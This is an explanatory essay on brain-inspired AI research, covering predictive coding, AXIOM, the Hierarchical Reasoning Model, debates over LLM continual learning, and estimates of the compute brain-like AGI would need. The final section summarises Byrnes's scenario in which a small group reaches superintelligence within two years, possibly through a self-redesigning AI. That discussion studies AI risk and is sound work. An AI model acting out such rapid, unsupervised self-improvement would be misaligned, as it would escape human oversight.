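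That is a large advance for predictive coding, but it gives engineers little reason to switch. The local method was slightly less accurate, and the network had to settle before each weight change, which took about as many rounds of updating as there were layers. Its main potential advantage is in hardware, where a circuit could settle physically and each part could adjust itself without a central program. Kerjan and colleagues ran everything on graphics processors and think it is unclear whether such networks would suit analogue hardware.

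### AXIOM and active inference

Active inference applies Friston's free energy principle to choosing actions. An agent imagines several plans and prefers those that it expects to bring reward and to teach it something about how the world works. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, used it to build a game-playing program at the company VERSES. For each plan, AXIOM adds up over the imagined steps

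score = expected log-probability of reward + expected information gain

AXIOM has no neural network and doesn't use backpropagation. One part groups the pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. A third describes movement as a set of simple patterns, such as falling or sliding, and a fourth learns what happens when objects meet. If nothing in the model explains a new observation well enough, AXIOM adds a component. Every 500 frames it checks for components it can merge, which lets it generalise from a few events, for example to predict that the player loses points when a ball hits the floor.

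The researchers tested it on ten simple games of their own, with 10,000 steps in each. They compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two deep reinforcement learning programs known for learning from little data. BBF learns directly from reward, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. The table gives the average total score over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
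| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six games and tied for first in two. Heins and colleagues describe it as "higher, or on par" in every game, but it came last in Cross and Drive. The results for Cross varied a lot between runs, but those for Drive were consistent enough to show that BBF really did better.

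The large wins in Gold and Hunt don't seem to come from the active inference part. When the researchers removed the information gain term, the average score rose in eight of the ten games, including these two. By contrast, removing the merging step cut the score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM's built-in assumptions about objects probably help too, since every game consists of plainly coloured shapes that move in simple ways. As with Monty's built-in geometry, the results show that the right assumptions reduce the amount of data a system needs. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that people designed these assumptions and that AXIOM would need to discover its own for more complex games.

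AXIOM is also small, with at most 1.6 million parameters compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds, but planning takes another 252 to 534 milliseconds. Each step therefore takes at least twice as long as BBF's, which takes 135 milliseconds. The paper gives no scores for frontier language models on these games.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A more widely publicised claim concerned reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described a network inspired by the way brain areas work at different speeds. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module, L, and a slow module, H:

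z(L) ← f(z(L), z(H), x) at every step

z(H) ← g(z(H), z(L)) once every T steps

HRM's fast module works on the problem until its state has nearly settled. The slow module then updates, which gives the fast one a new starting point. Wang and colleagues compare this to the way some cortical areas plan while others do detailed work, though they say the modules don't correspond to particular brain rhythms. An outer loop repeats the process from where it stopped so that the network can improve its answer. HRM trains by backpropagation, but only through the last step of each module, which saves memory.

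The main test of HRM was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the solver must apply to a new grid. HRM has only 27 million parameters and started from random weights. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3%, ahead of 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested HRM on hidden puzzles and described the tests in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on these puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. The outer loop contributed much more, especially during training. Most of the performance came from training on the example grids of the test puzzles themselves, and training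 on other puzzles helped only a little.

The Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor to HRM, supports this result. It uses one small network to revise its answer up to 16 times. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes HRM's success largely to repeated processing. The brain has many feedback loops, so HRM's designers could still credit it as the inspiration for the repeated processing. But engineers had used recurrent networks for decades, and refining an answer in repeated steps is a standard method in numerical computing.

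Large models have since outscored HRM by a wide margin. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for Anthropic's model of that name. HRM and its successor still perform remarkably well for their size, but each has to train on the puzzles it will face and needs new training to do anything else.

### A loop that solves Sudoku

Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, combined repeated processing with predictive coding by joining the first and last hidden layers of a shallow network to form a loop. A signal can go around the loop many times, as if through a very deep network, while an error has to cross at most four layers. This avoids the fading of errors that limits ordinary predictive coding networks to about seven layers.

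The network was trained on 180,000 Sudoku puzzles and tested on 18,000 others. The best version has only 105,000 parameters and feeds each answer back in as the starting point for the next attempt. It solved 85.7% of the puzzles when it was given each one once. Accuracy rose to 99.3% when it was given 1,024 copies of each puzzle, with the digits swapped around, and the answer with the highest confidence was used. On the hardest puzzles, the extra copies raised accuracy from 45% to 95%.

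A simpler version of the network took longer on Sudoku puzzles that need longer chains of deduction, as a person would, but the more accurate version showed this pattern only weakly. Salvatori and Forasassi don't report scores for frontier models on these puzzles, and a short conventional search program can solve any valid Sudoku. The test is still useful for comparing learning methods because nobody gave the network the rules.

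They also trained an 8.7-million-parameter transformer on 48 million tokens (short pieces of text). Its perplexity on a standard test of Wikipedia articles was 110.8, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 111 equally likely tokens each time. The same network scored 112.6 when they trained it with exact, non-local gradients. OpenAI's GPT-2, a far larger model, scored about 17.5 on the same articles in 2019. Its score was calculated by counting the text differently, but that wouldn't explain such a large gap. The local rule can therefore train a small language model as well as a conventional method can, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a model large enough to be useful.

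### Networks that resemble brain activity

Some researchers argue for a network as a model of the brain by comparing its activity with brain scans. In one common method, they show the same pictures to people and to the network, then check whether pairs of pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network. Suppose the brain's responses to a dog and a cat differ by 1 unit, and each differs from its response to a car by 5. A network with differences of 2, 10 and 10 would match perfectly, because the method compares only the relative sizes of the differences. In a related method, researchers fit a formula that predicts brain activity from network activity, then test it on new pictures.

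*Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) compared several networks with brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs. In the main network, each level predicts its own future input from video and learns only from its own errors. Against two standard image-recognition networks in seven visual areas, this network matched the brain significantly better in 7 of the 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

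This shows that local learning can produce brain-like activity, which earlier predictive coding networks had mostly failed to do. The brain may still learn in another way, because the same architecture also scored well when errors could pass between levels. Those versions beat the standard networks in 16 of 28 comparisons and lost in two. The versions closest to Rao and Ballard's theory, which subtract each prediction from the input, lost in 21 of 28. If such scores identified the brain's algorithm, they would be evidence against the best-known form of predictive coding.

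A network and a brain can arrive at the same pattern by different methods. A network can also match the brain for the wrong reason. For example, photographs of animals differ from photographs of rooms in colour and texture, so a network that responded only to texture might group them as the brain does. Gütlin and colleagues found, however, that the top-down predictions explained some brain activity that the rest of the network didn't, and that local training increased how much they explained in several areas. This makes it more plausible that the visual cortex uses prediction, but the evidence is still correlational.

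A better test would look at neurons while an animal learns. In the two-connection example, predictive coding moves the middle neuron from 0.5 to 0.7 before any connection changes, whereas backpropagation leaves it at 0.5. An experimenter could look for a similar shift just after an animal discovers its mistake. Failing to find one wouldn't rule out predictive coding, because the version with a very weak nudge would barely move the neuron.

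### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against copying the brain comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning. He argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. Chess programs that used massive search beat those built around human understanding of the game, and something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and vision. Computing power kept getting cheaper, so methods that could use more of it kept improving.

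This argument applies most directly to programs such as AXIOM and Monty, whose designers decided in advance that the world consists of objects with certain properties. It even applies to convolution, a structure borrowed from the visual cortex. In 2020, researchers at Google showed that transformers with very little built-in knowledge of how images are laid out could beat convolutional networks after training on hundreds of millions of pictures. With fewer pictures, the convolutional networks still did better.

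The best reply to Sutton's bitter lesson is that it favours general methods, and brains are good evidence about which ones work. A child learns language, physics and social rules with the same brain, from far less text than a language model needs. This ability is unlikely to come from built-in facts about the modern world, because evolution had no chance to supply them. Temporal-difference learning, the kind of method Sutton recommends, drew on the psychology of animal learning. Byrnes and Hawkins are also looking for a general learning algorithm, so the bitter lesson doesn't rule out their projects, although it does suggest that they should build in as little else as possible.

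Marblestone adds that engineers may be studying the wrong part of the brain. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored the training signals that determine what a system learns. He hopes the brain's innate teaching circuits will provide a "sweet lesson" about these signals. They are worth studying because evolution has tested them over hundreds of millions of years. But evolution selected them for helping animals survive and reproduce, so engineers would still have to find out which ones help a machine learn.

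## Can large language models get there without brain-like learning?

Large language models (LLMs) might reach general intelligence without brain-like learning, but nobody has shown that they can. They are the greatest success so far of the general methods that Sutton's bitter lesson favours. Byrnes still expects AGI to come from something else. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He disagrees, largely because LLMs don't keep learning as people do.

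### What imitation leaves out

An LLM learns to predict text that people wrote, so it can write by outputting likely tokens one after another. This is imitation learning, or training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, Byrnes says that nothing in biology works this way. A baby who hears people talk learns what to expect from them but still has to learn to speak by trying, whereas an LLM's predictions are already text. He thinks the overwhelming majority of what LLMs can do comes from imitation. Imitation may make them easier to keep obedient, but in his view it also stops them from working things out far beyond what people already know, as human societies have done.

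Developers also use reinforcement learning, which lets a model find methods that no person showed it. Byrnes thinks this matters less than the first stage of training, citing the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on data for that stage. The spending shows that the data is valuable, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning adds.

His other argument applies however the developer trained the model. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and Byrnes thinks this rules out what he calls real continual learning. One of his examples of such learning is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with random weights and became an expert at chess and Go by changing them over millions of games against itself. A person changes just as thoroughly over 20 years in a new career. Both acquire new ways of thinking, build on what they learned earlier, and discover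 things nobody showed them. Byrnes doubts that any set of notes could let a 15-year-old skip those 20 years.

He imagines sealing a datacentre full of geniuses for the equivalent of a century. He thinks human geniuses would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but LLMs with fixed weights would not, even with unlimited room for notes. He expects much less difference over a single minute, because people can't learn much in that time either.

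Perhaps an LLM could learn to imitate the process of learning. Byrnes considers a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, trained to imitate another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout. The other program improves by changing its weights. After its own training ends, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of those changes using only its temporary activity. Work by von Oswald and colleagues in 2022 suggests that transformers can imitate a few steps of weight change. One of Byrnes's readers puts the limit at roughly one step per layer, however long the input is.

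Several research groups have nevertheless reported transformers that learn how to learn by watching another program improve, a method they call algorithm distillation. Byrnes thinks they confuse learning a skill with learning how to acquire skills. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding the weak point of a video game's final monster can then win in five minutes, but only by copying what the friend discovered. He suggests training a transformer on another program's early progress, from well before that program mastered the game, and checking whether the transformer goes on to play better than anything it saw.

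In a similar experiment on a tiny scale, another reader trained a recurrent network to imitate a standard rule for choosing between slot machines over 50 turns, and reported that the network was still learning successfully at turn 100. The network did go beyond its training, but the rule requires tracking only a count and an average for each machine.

### Linear algebra from a textbook

Linear algebra is the mathematics of matrices, which are grids of numbers that can represent operations such as rotating or stretching a shape. Suppose a developer removed all of it from an LLM's training data, along with everything people later built on it, and then put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to answer hard questions that the books don't cover or to extend the subject, but nobody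 has run the experiment.

Byrnes's reason is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector, for example, is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, which makes no sense to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix does. A person could get through the book in weeks or months, because each chapter changes her brain and makes the next one easier to read. An LLM with fixed weights doesn't change in this way, so the later chapters don't get easier. Byrnes thinks it would do no better with the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject in the 19th century.

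The technical premise concerns how many steps the model can take one after another. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers. If h(l, t) is the activity in layer l for the token at position t, then

h(l, t) = f(h(l − 1, 1), h(l − 1, 2), …, h(l − 1, t))

Here f is the calculation that layer l has learned. Each layer can use the results of the layer below for all the tokens so far, but it can't use the results of a higher layer. For example, when layer 4 processes the 72nd token, it can't use layer 7's results for the 12th. A model with 100 layers therefore has about 100 sequential steps to get from bare words to an understanding of eigenvectors, although it can do many calculations in parallel at each step.

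Generating text adds more steps. When the model writes a token, it feeds the outcome of all 100 layers back in at the bottom, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to

100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 steps in a row

But only the choice of token gets from the top layer back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits per token. Byrnes adds that the model's reasoning is just more text in the window, like an extra chapter of the textbook. If the model can't make sense of matrices within one pass through its layers, it will have the same trouble with its own notes about them.

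This is less of a problem for routine work. To check whether (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the model can copy the multiplication rule from the book and write

First row: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3

Second row: 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

The result, (3, 3), is three times (1, 1), so the answer is yes. Each line needs only arithmetic the model can already do. Byrnes accepts that an LLM could follow rules like this without understanding them, but he doesn't think that would let it make progress on the subject.

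One critic thinks written reasoning could go much further. The model could write an explanation of matrices suited to its own early layers. At the end of the passage, those layers would form a compact representation of the idea, which later tokens could use much like knowledge in the weights. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing explanations that work, trying several versions, and noticing when it hasn't understood one. The critic concedes that current models are bad at this and that the training would be inefficient.

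Byrnes's position requires that no possible text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass, which is a very strong claim. He hasn't shown how many layers an explanation would need. Getting from ordinary numbers to eigenvectors might take only ten or twenty steps, though each step might need several layers. His premise is plausible for a whole new science, but nobody has measured the limit.

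If Byrnes is right, the model's score on problems that combine several new concepts would stay very low however long it reasoned, and would rise only after the developer trained the textbooks into its weights. If his critics are right, the score would rise with more reasoning, and rise further if the model had learned through reinforcement learning to take notes on other subjects. Linear algebra would be hard to use in a real test, because removing it would also remove much of modern physics, statistics and computer graphics. A small branch of mathematics with few applications would be easier to remove.

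### Better notes or new weights?

For many jobs, notes may be enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a model that ends each task by writing short memories, which stay in its context window, and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and a task takes up half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it will run out of room in

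(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and compress them. To improve the notes, the developer could reward a model for how well fresh copies perform with them on similar tasks and some unrelated ones, and penalize it for longer notes. The essay's author calls this training method an untested sketch and agrees that real gains in intelligence would come only with new models.

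Byrnes would say that such a system stores information without gaining understanding. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man would need years of study before he could start. But most work doesn't require learning an entirely new science. A new accountant mainly has to learn how a particular firm does things, and good notes could cover much of that.

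Other researchers want to change the weights. New training tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) describes how developers try to avoid it. (Transformer is also the name of a news site about AI.) Besides mixing in old data, they can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W alone and adds the product of two much thinner grids of numbers:

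W(new) = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Adapters of this size take few resources to train, but they suit small adjustments better than large new skills.

In February 2026 Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately turns it into an adapter. This moves material from the context window into weights without slow training. Byrnes doesn't count it as real continual learning. One of his critics asks whether adapters with as many weights as the model itself would qualify, since they would have far more room for new concepts.

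Google has tried changing the network's design. Its Titans system runs a small memory module beside a frozen main model and changes the module's weights when something surprising happens. Its Nested Learning method, which appeared in November 2025, uses fast layers to absorb new material and slow layers to protect old knowledge. HOPE, a model built with this method, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't measure whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He wants a system that collects its own training data from new experience and works out what problem it is trying to solve. Monty hasn't been shown to meet that standard either, since people labelled every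 object in its continual-learning test.

All this makes the line between an LLM and a new kind of AI hard to draw. A program that gathered lessons from an LLM's work and kept training them into the LLM's weights would be a real continual learner by Byrnes's definition, even if the network were an ordinary transformer. He thinks a closed group of LLMs couldn't invent useful concepts and train themselves on them, but that doesn't follow from the limits of fixed weights. One commenter who had long argued that learning in the context window wouldn't be enough says that relying on this view made their forecasts worse, and now leans towards betting that slightly cleverer rounds of retraining will be enough.

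People at AI companies, which have a stake in the answer, also disagree about how hard continual learning is. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers continual learning a major obstacle.

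LLMs might also reach AGI indirectly, by helping to build a successor that learns continually. A model doesn't need to have an ability itself to help design a system that has it. The critic who defends written reasoning argues that automating AI research may not require concepts as new as linear algebra once was. Statistics, deep learning and software engineering already have well-developed ideas, and researchers can still find many improvements by combining them. But the missing learning algorithm might be the kind of new idea that LLMs are bad at finding.

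### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children learn language from far less text than LLMs do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of data, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, the ratio is

15,000,000,000,000 × 0.75 / 100,000,000 = 112,500

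The comparison exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because Llama 3 learned more than a 13-year-old has, including programming, several languages, and a good deal of medicine and law.

It also counts only words, and a child can see, touch and experiment. In 2006 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A four-year-old has been awake for around 16,000 hours, which comes to

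16,000 × 3,600 × 10,000,000 / 8 = 7.2 × 10¹³ bytes

Fifteen trillion tokens at four bytes each make 6 × 10¹³ bytes, which is about the same. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used this kind of calculation to argue that text alone isn't enough. But much of what the eye sends is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk fluently, so visual data can't be the main reason children need so few words.

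Evolution also gave people learning rules and drives through their genes. People therefore probably learn more efficiently than LLMs, which supports the search for brain-like algorithms. But LLMs may still match human abilities in subjects that people have already written about at length, because a company can buy or collect more text. The difference in efficiency matters most in new subjects, where nobody has written the training data yet.

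### The results of 2026

METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. It found that GPT-4, released in 2023, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 minutes. METR's May 2026 figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the longest its tests can measure reliably. One of Byrnes's readers points out that, ten years ago, his argument might have seemed to rule out even eight-hour tasks, since a person learns while working on an unfamiliar program.

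Byrnes replies that an LLM doesn't need to learn during such tasks. One widely used training set contains about 2 billion lines of code, which would take a person a century to read without sleeping. He thinks someone who had read it all could finish METR's eight-hour tasks by recombining familiar ideas. He may be right, but a critic could fairly object that almost any success would fit this explanation. Byrnes needs to specify in advance which tasks can't be done by recombination, as he does with linear algebra.

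ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of learning on the spot. It gives players unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% for that model. On the same day, ARC Prize measured 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. At least in games, managing the context window well can apparently make up for much of what a model loses by not updating its weights.

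But people work out the games quickly, so the games don't test learning that builds up over months. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh notes in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that the benchmark covers only part of human intelligence.

The mathematical results are harder for Byrnes to explain. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a computer language whose software checks every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents on the problem,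 using a model the public can't access.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same model. Many have Lean proofs, but according to The Next Web, OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians will have to check those in the usual way. For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

Byrnes had written that LLMs, despite their achievements in mathematics, hadn't produced useful new conceptual frameworks. A proof that eluded people for 90 years might have required one, or it might have come from an enormous search through combinations of known methods. To tell which, mathematicians could look for new concepts in the proofs and check whether the agents used them in later work without any change to the agents' weights. If they did, that would be strong evidence against his view. He made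 his argument months before these results, so it doesn't address them.

Byrnes pointed out, in discussing an earlier system, that people developed mathematics without software to tell them when a proof was wrong. An LLM that depends on such software might do much worse at founding a company, where mistakes can take years to show up. The objection matters little in practice for mathematics itself, because the software exists.

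Most benchmarks can't settle the argument, because they measure how well a model performs, not how much it improves with experience. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, made this complaint in a conference talk about tests that would measure learning directly. Such tests would check, for example, whether an agent gets more efficient at querying a database and how it copes when the task changes.

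### What if AGI needs a new method?

Others share Byrnes's expectation. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun, who said before leaving Meta in 2025 that scaling up LLMs wouldn't by itself produce human-level AI. Sutskever says the field has returned to an "age of research" after five years in which companies mostly made models bigger. The psychologist Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with other methods. But the article also finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

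The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that needing a new method doesn't necessarily make AGI distant. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an equally important advance. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so an advance of that size might take another 16. He also gives a 25% chance that an advance like the transformer will come within three years, and the same chance that one like deep learning will come within five.

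These figures match a simple formula. If a years have passed since the last advance, and the present is equally likely to be any point between that advance and the next, the chance of the next one coming within r years is

P = r / (a + r)

For the transformer, 3 / (9 + 3) = 25%. For deep learning, 5.3 / (16 + 5.3) gives about the same.

Alexander thinks the true wait could be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI may soon help them. He also expects companies to keep scaling LLMs as long as that works. If it stopped working, he thinks they would try alternatives researchers had already proposed and be making progress again within months.

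Alexander is right that even if LLMs aren't enough, AGI might not be decades away. But his percentages have little support, since they depend on which past discoveries he counts as equally important. They are also estimates of the chance of another advance as big as the transformer, which might not be the advance AGI needs. The limited results from predictive coding and Monty suggest that the alternatives may not be ready. Byrnes, who thinks a new method is essential, expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take less time or more.

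## How much computing would brain-like AGI need, and how fast would it arrive?

A computer that does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second is probably fast enough to match a human brain, if it runs the right program. A single data-centre chip is already faster than that. Nobody knows how long it will take to find the program. Byrnes expects superintelligence within two years of the first signs that someone has found it, while his critics expect a slower transition with more warning.

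### Counting spikes

The most thorough estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measures computing in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is, for example, adding or multiplying two numbers. His main method counts how often spikes arrive at synapses and then asks how much arithmetic each arrival needs:

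FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

The brain has nearly 10¹¹ neurons, with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the average is far lower because firing uses energy. According to one calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimates an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

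The simplest model uses one operation per spike to add the synapse's strength to the next cell's voltage. But a real spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike to cover this and other complications.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
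| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The uncertainties multiply, so the high answer is 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 times the low one. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives

10^14.5 × 10^−0.5 × 10 = 10¹⁵

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that this is enough.

The formula leaves out the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. A simple model of that takes 5,000 to 13,000 operations a second per neuron, or around 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million per neuron, or 10¹⁷ for the brain. Some researchers have trained deep networks to imitate single cells, and the most demanding of these would bring the total to 10²¹. Neuroscientists don't know which model captures everything about a neuron that matters for thought.

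Physics gives a rough ceiling. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

Carlsmith doesn't consider this kind of argument airtight, but he puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

### A gaming PC or a data centre?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes starts from the same method and arrives at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he calls a very conservative upper bound. He prefers a count of 10¹⁴ synapses because the higher estimate assumes every neuron has as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also thinks one operation per spike is enough. He would then divide by perhaps another 100, since a program that used the brain's learning method directly wouldn't have to simulate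 cells, though he admits he gives no justification for that number.

His best illustration is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to emulate it exactly struggled to reach full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, while less exact emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. But those programmers knew what the console was supposed to do. Nobody yet knows which details of the brain can be left out safely, so the factor of 100 is a guess.

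Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-speed AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes researchers have already spent about three years making the algorithm efficient.

Data-centre chips are much faster than gaming cards. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for that chip at 8-bit precision, which Carlsmith guesses would be precise enough. (NVIDIA gives 72 × 10¹⁵ for a machine with eight of them. That is twice as many per chip, apparently because the company counts multiplications by zero that the chip can skip.)

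| Estimate | FLOP/s | B200 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the main range | 10¹³ | 0.002 |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 0.02 |
| Middle of the main range | 10¹⁵ | 0.2 |
| High end of the main range | 10¹⁷ | 22 |
| Over 90% likely to be enough | 10²¹ | 222,000 |

### Memory, training and failed attempts

The table assumes that the chip never waits for data. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that graphics chips reach their top speed only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. Most synapses in a brain are inactive at any given moment, so a chip simulating one would waste much of its time fetching data for the few active ones.

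Suppose there are 10¹⁴ synapses, each receives one spike a second, and its strength takes up one byte, which the chip has to read at every spike. According to SemiAnalysis, a B200 can hold 180 gigabytes and read 8 terabytes a second. The brain would then need

Storage: 10¹⁴ / (1.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 556 chips

Reading: 10¹⁴ / (8 × 10¹²) = 12.5 chips

The arithmetic for those spikes, at one operation each, would use about 2% of one chip's computing capacity. On these assumptions, memory is by far the bigger problem.

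Byrnes answers that a person's knowledge would fit in much less space. He first guessed that an adult stores no more than 10 gigabytes, partly by comparison with language models. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A B200 could hold 100 gigabytes, but an RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes, could not. Byrnes nevertheless stands by his 75%. He also admitted that he had confused the knowledge a system holds with the space it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of mostly false hypotheses. Developers can remove the false ones when training ends, but an AGI that kept learning would still need the space.

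Training also costs much more than running. Twenty years last about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at the middle estimate a system that learned as efficiently as a person would reach the level of a 20-year-old after

10¹⁵ × 6.3 × 10⁸ = 6.3 × 10²³ operations

This is about 3% of the 2 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need around a thousandth of GPT-4's total.

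But those figures are for a single successful run. Researchers who don't know the algorithm would also need computing for failed runs, and a thousand of those at this size would use about 30 times as much computing as GPT-4. Smaller trials would use less, but they could mislead researchers, because a method that works only at a large scale would look like a failure.

### Why Byrnes expects a sudden arrival

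*Foom & Doom 1* argues that a small group could go from an obscure research program to superintelligence with almost no warning. It assumes that LLMs will fall short and that intelligence has a fairly simple core, found in the cortex, that nobody has yet worked out.

Byrnes's claim that a small group could build brain-like AGI depends on the hardware. If training takes about ten good graphics chips, a start-up or a university laboratory can afford it. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to use the method once it is known. Cheap hardware is also one reason he expects no product launch before AGI, since a group with such low costs doesn't need customers to pay for bigger computers. If training took a large data centre, a company that already owned one would probably build AGI first.

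The speed depends on a separate premise, that very little work lies between the first impressive system and superintelligence. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years, whereas *AI 2027*, a scenario about LLMs, imagines millions. A brain-like system wouldn't get the head start that LLMs get from imitation and would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Byrnes therefore thinks that by the time it can do intellectual work that LLMs can't, it will already have nearly all the parts it needs for superintelligence. Its developers could then add neurons, speed it up, make it more curious and run many copies.

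Byrnes therefore expects AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in two years at most. A single training run might even be enough, perhaps within a week. This wouldn't require the AI to redesign itself, though he thinks it could do so, which would shorten the process further.

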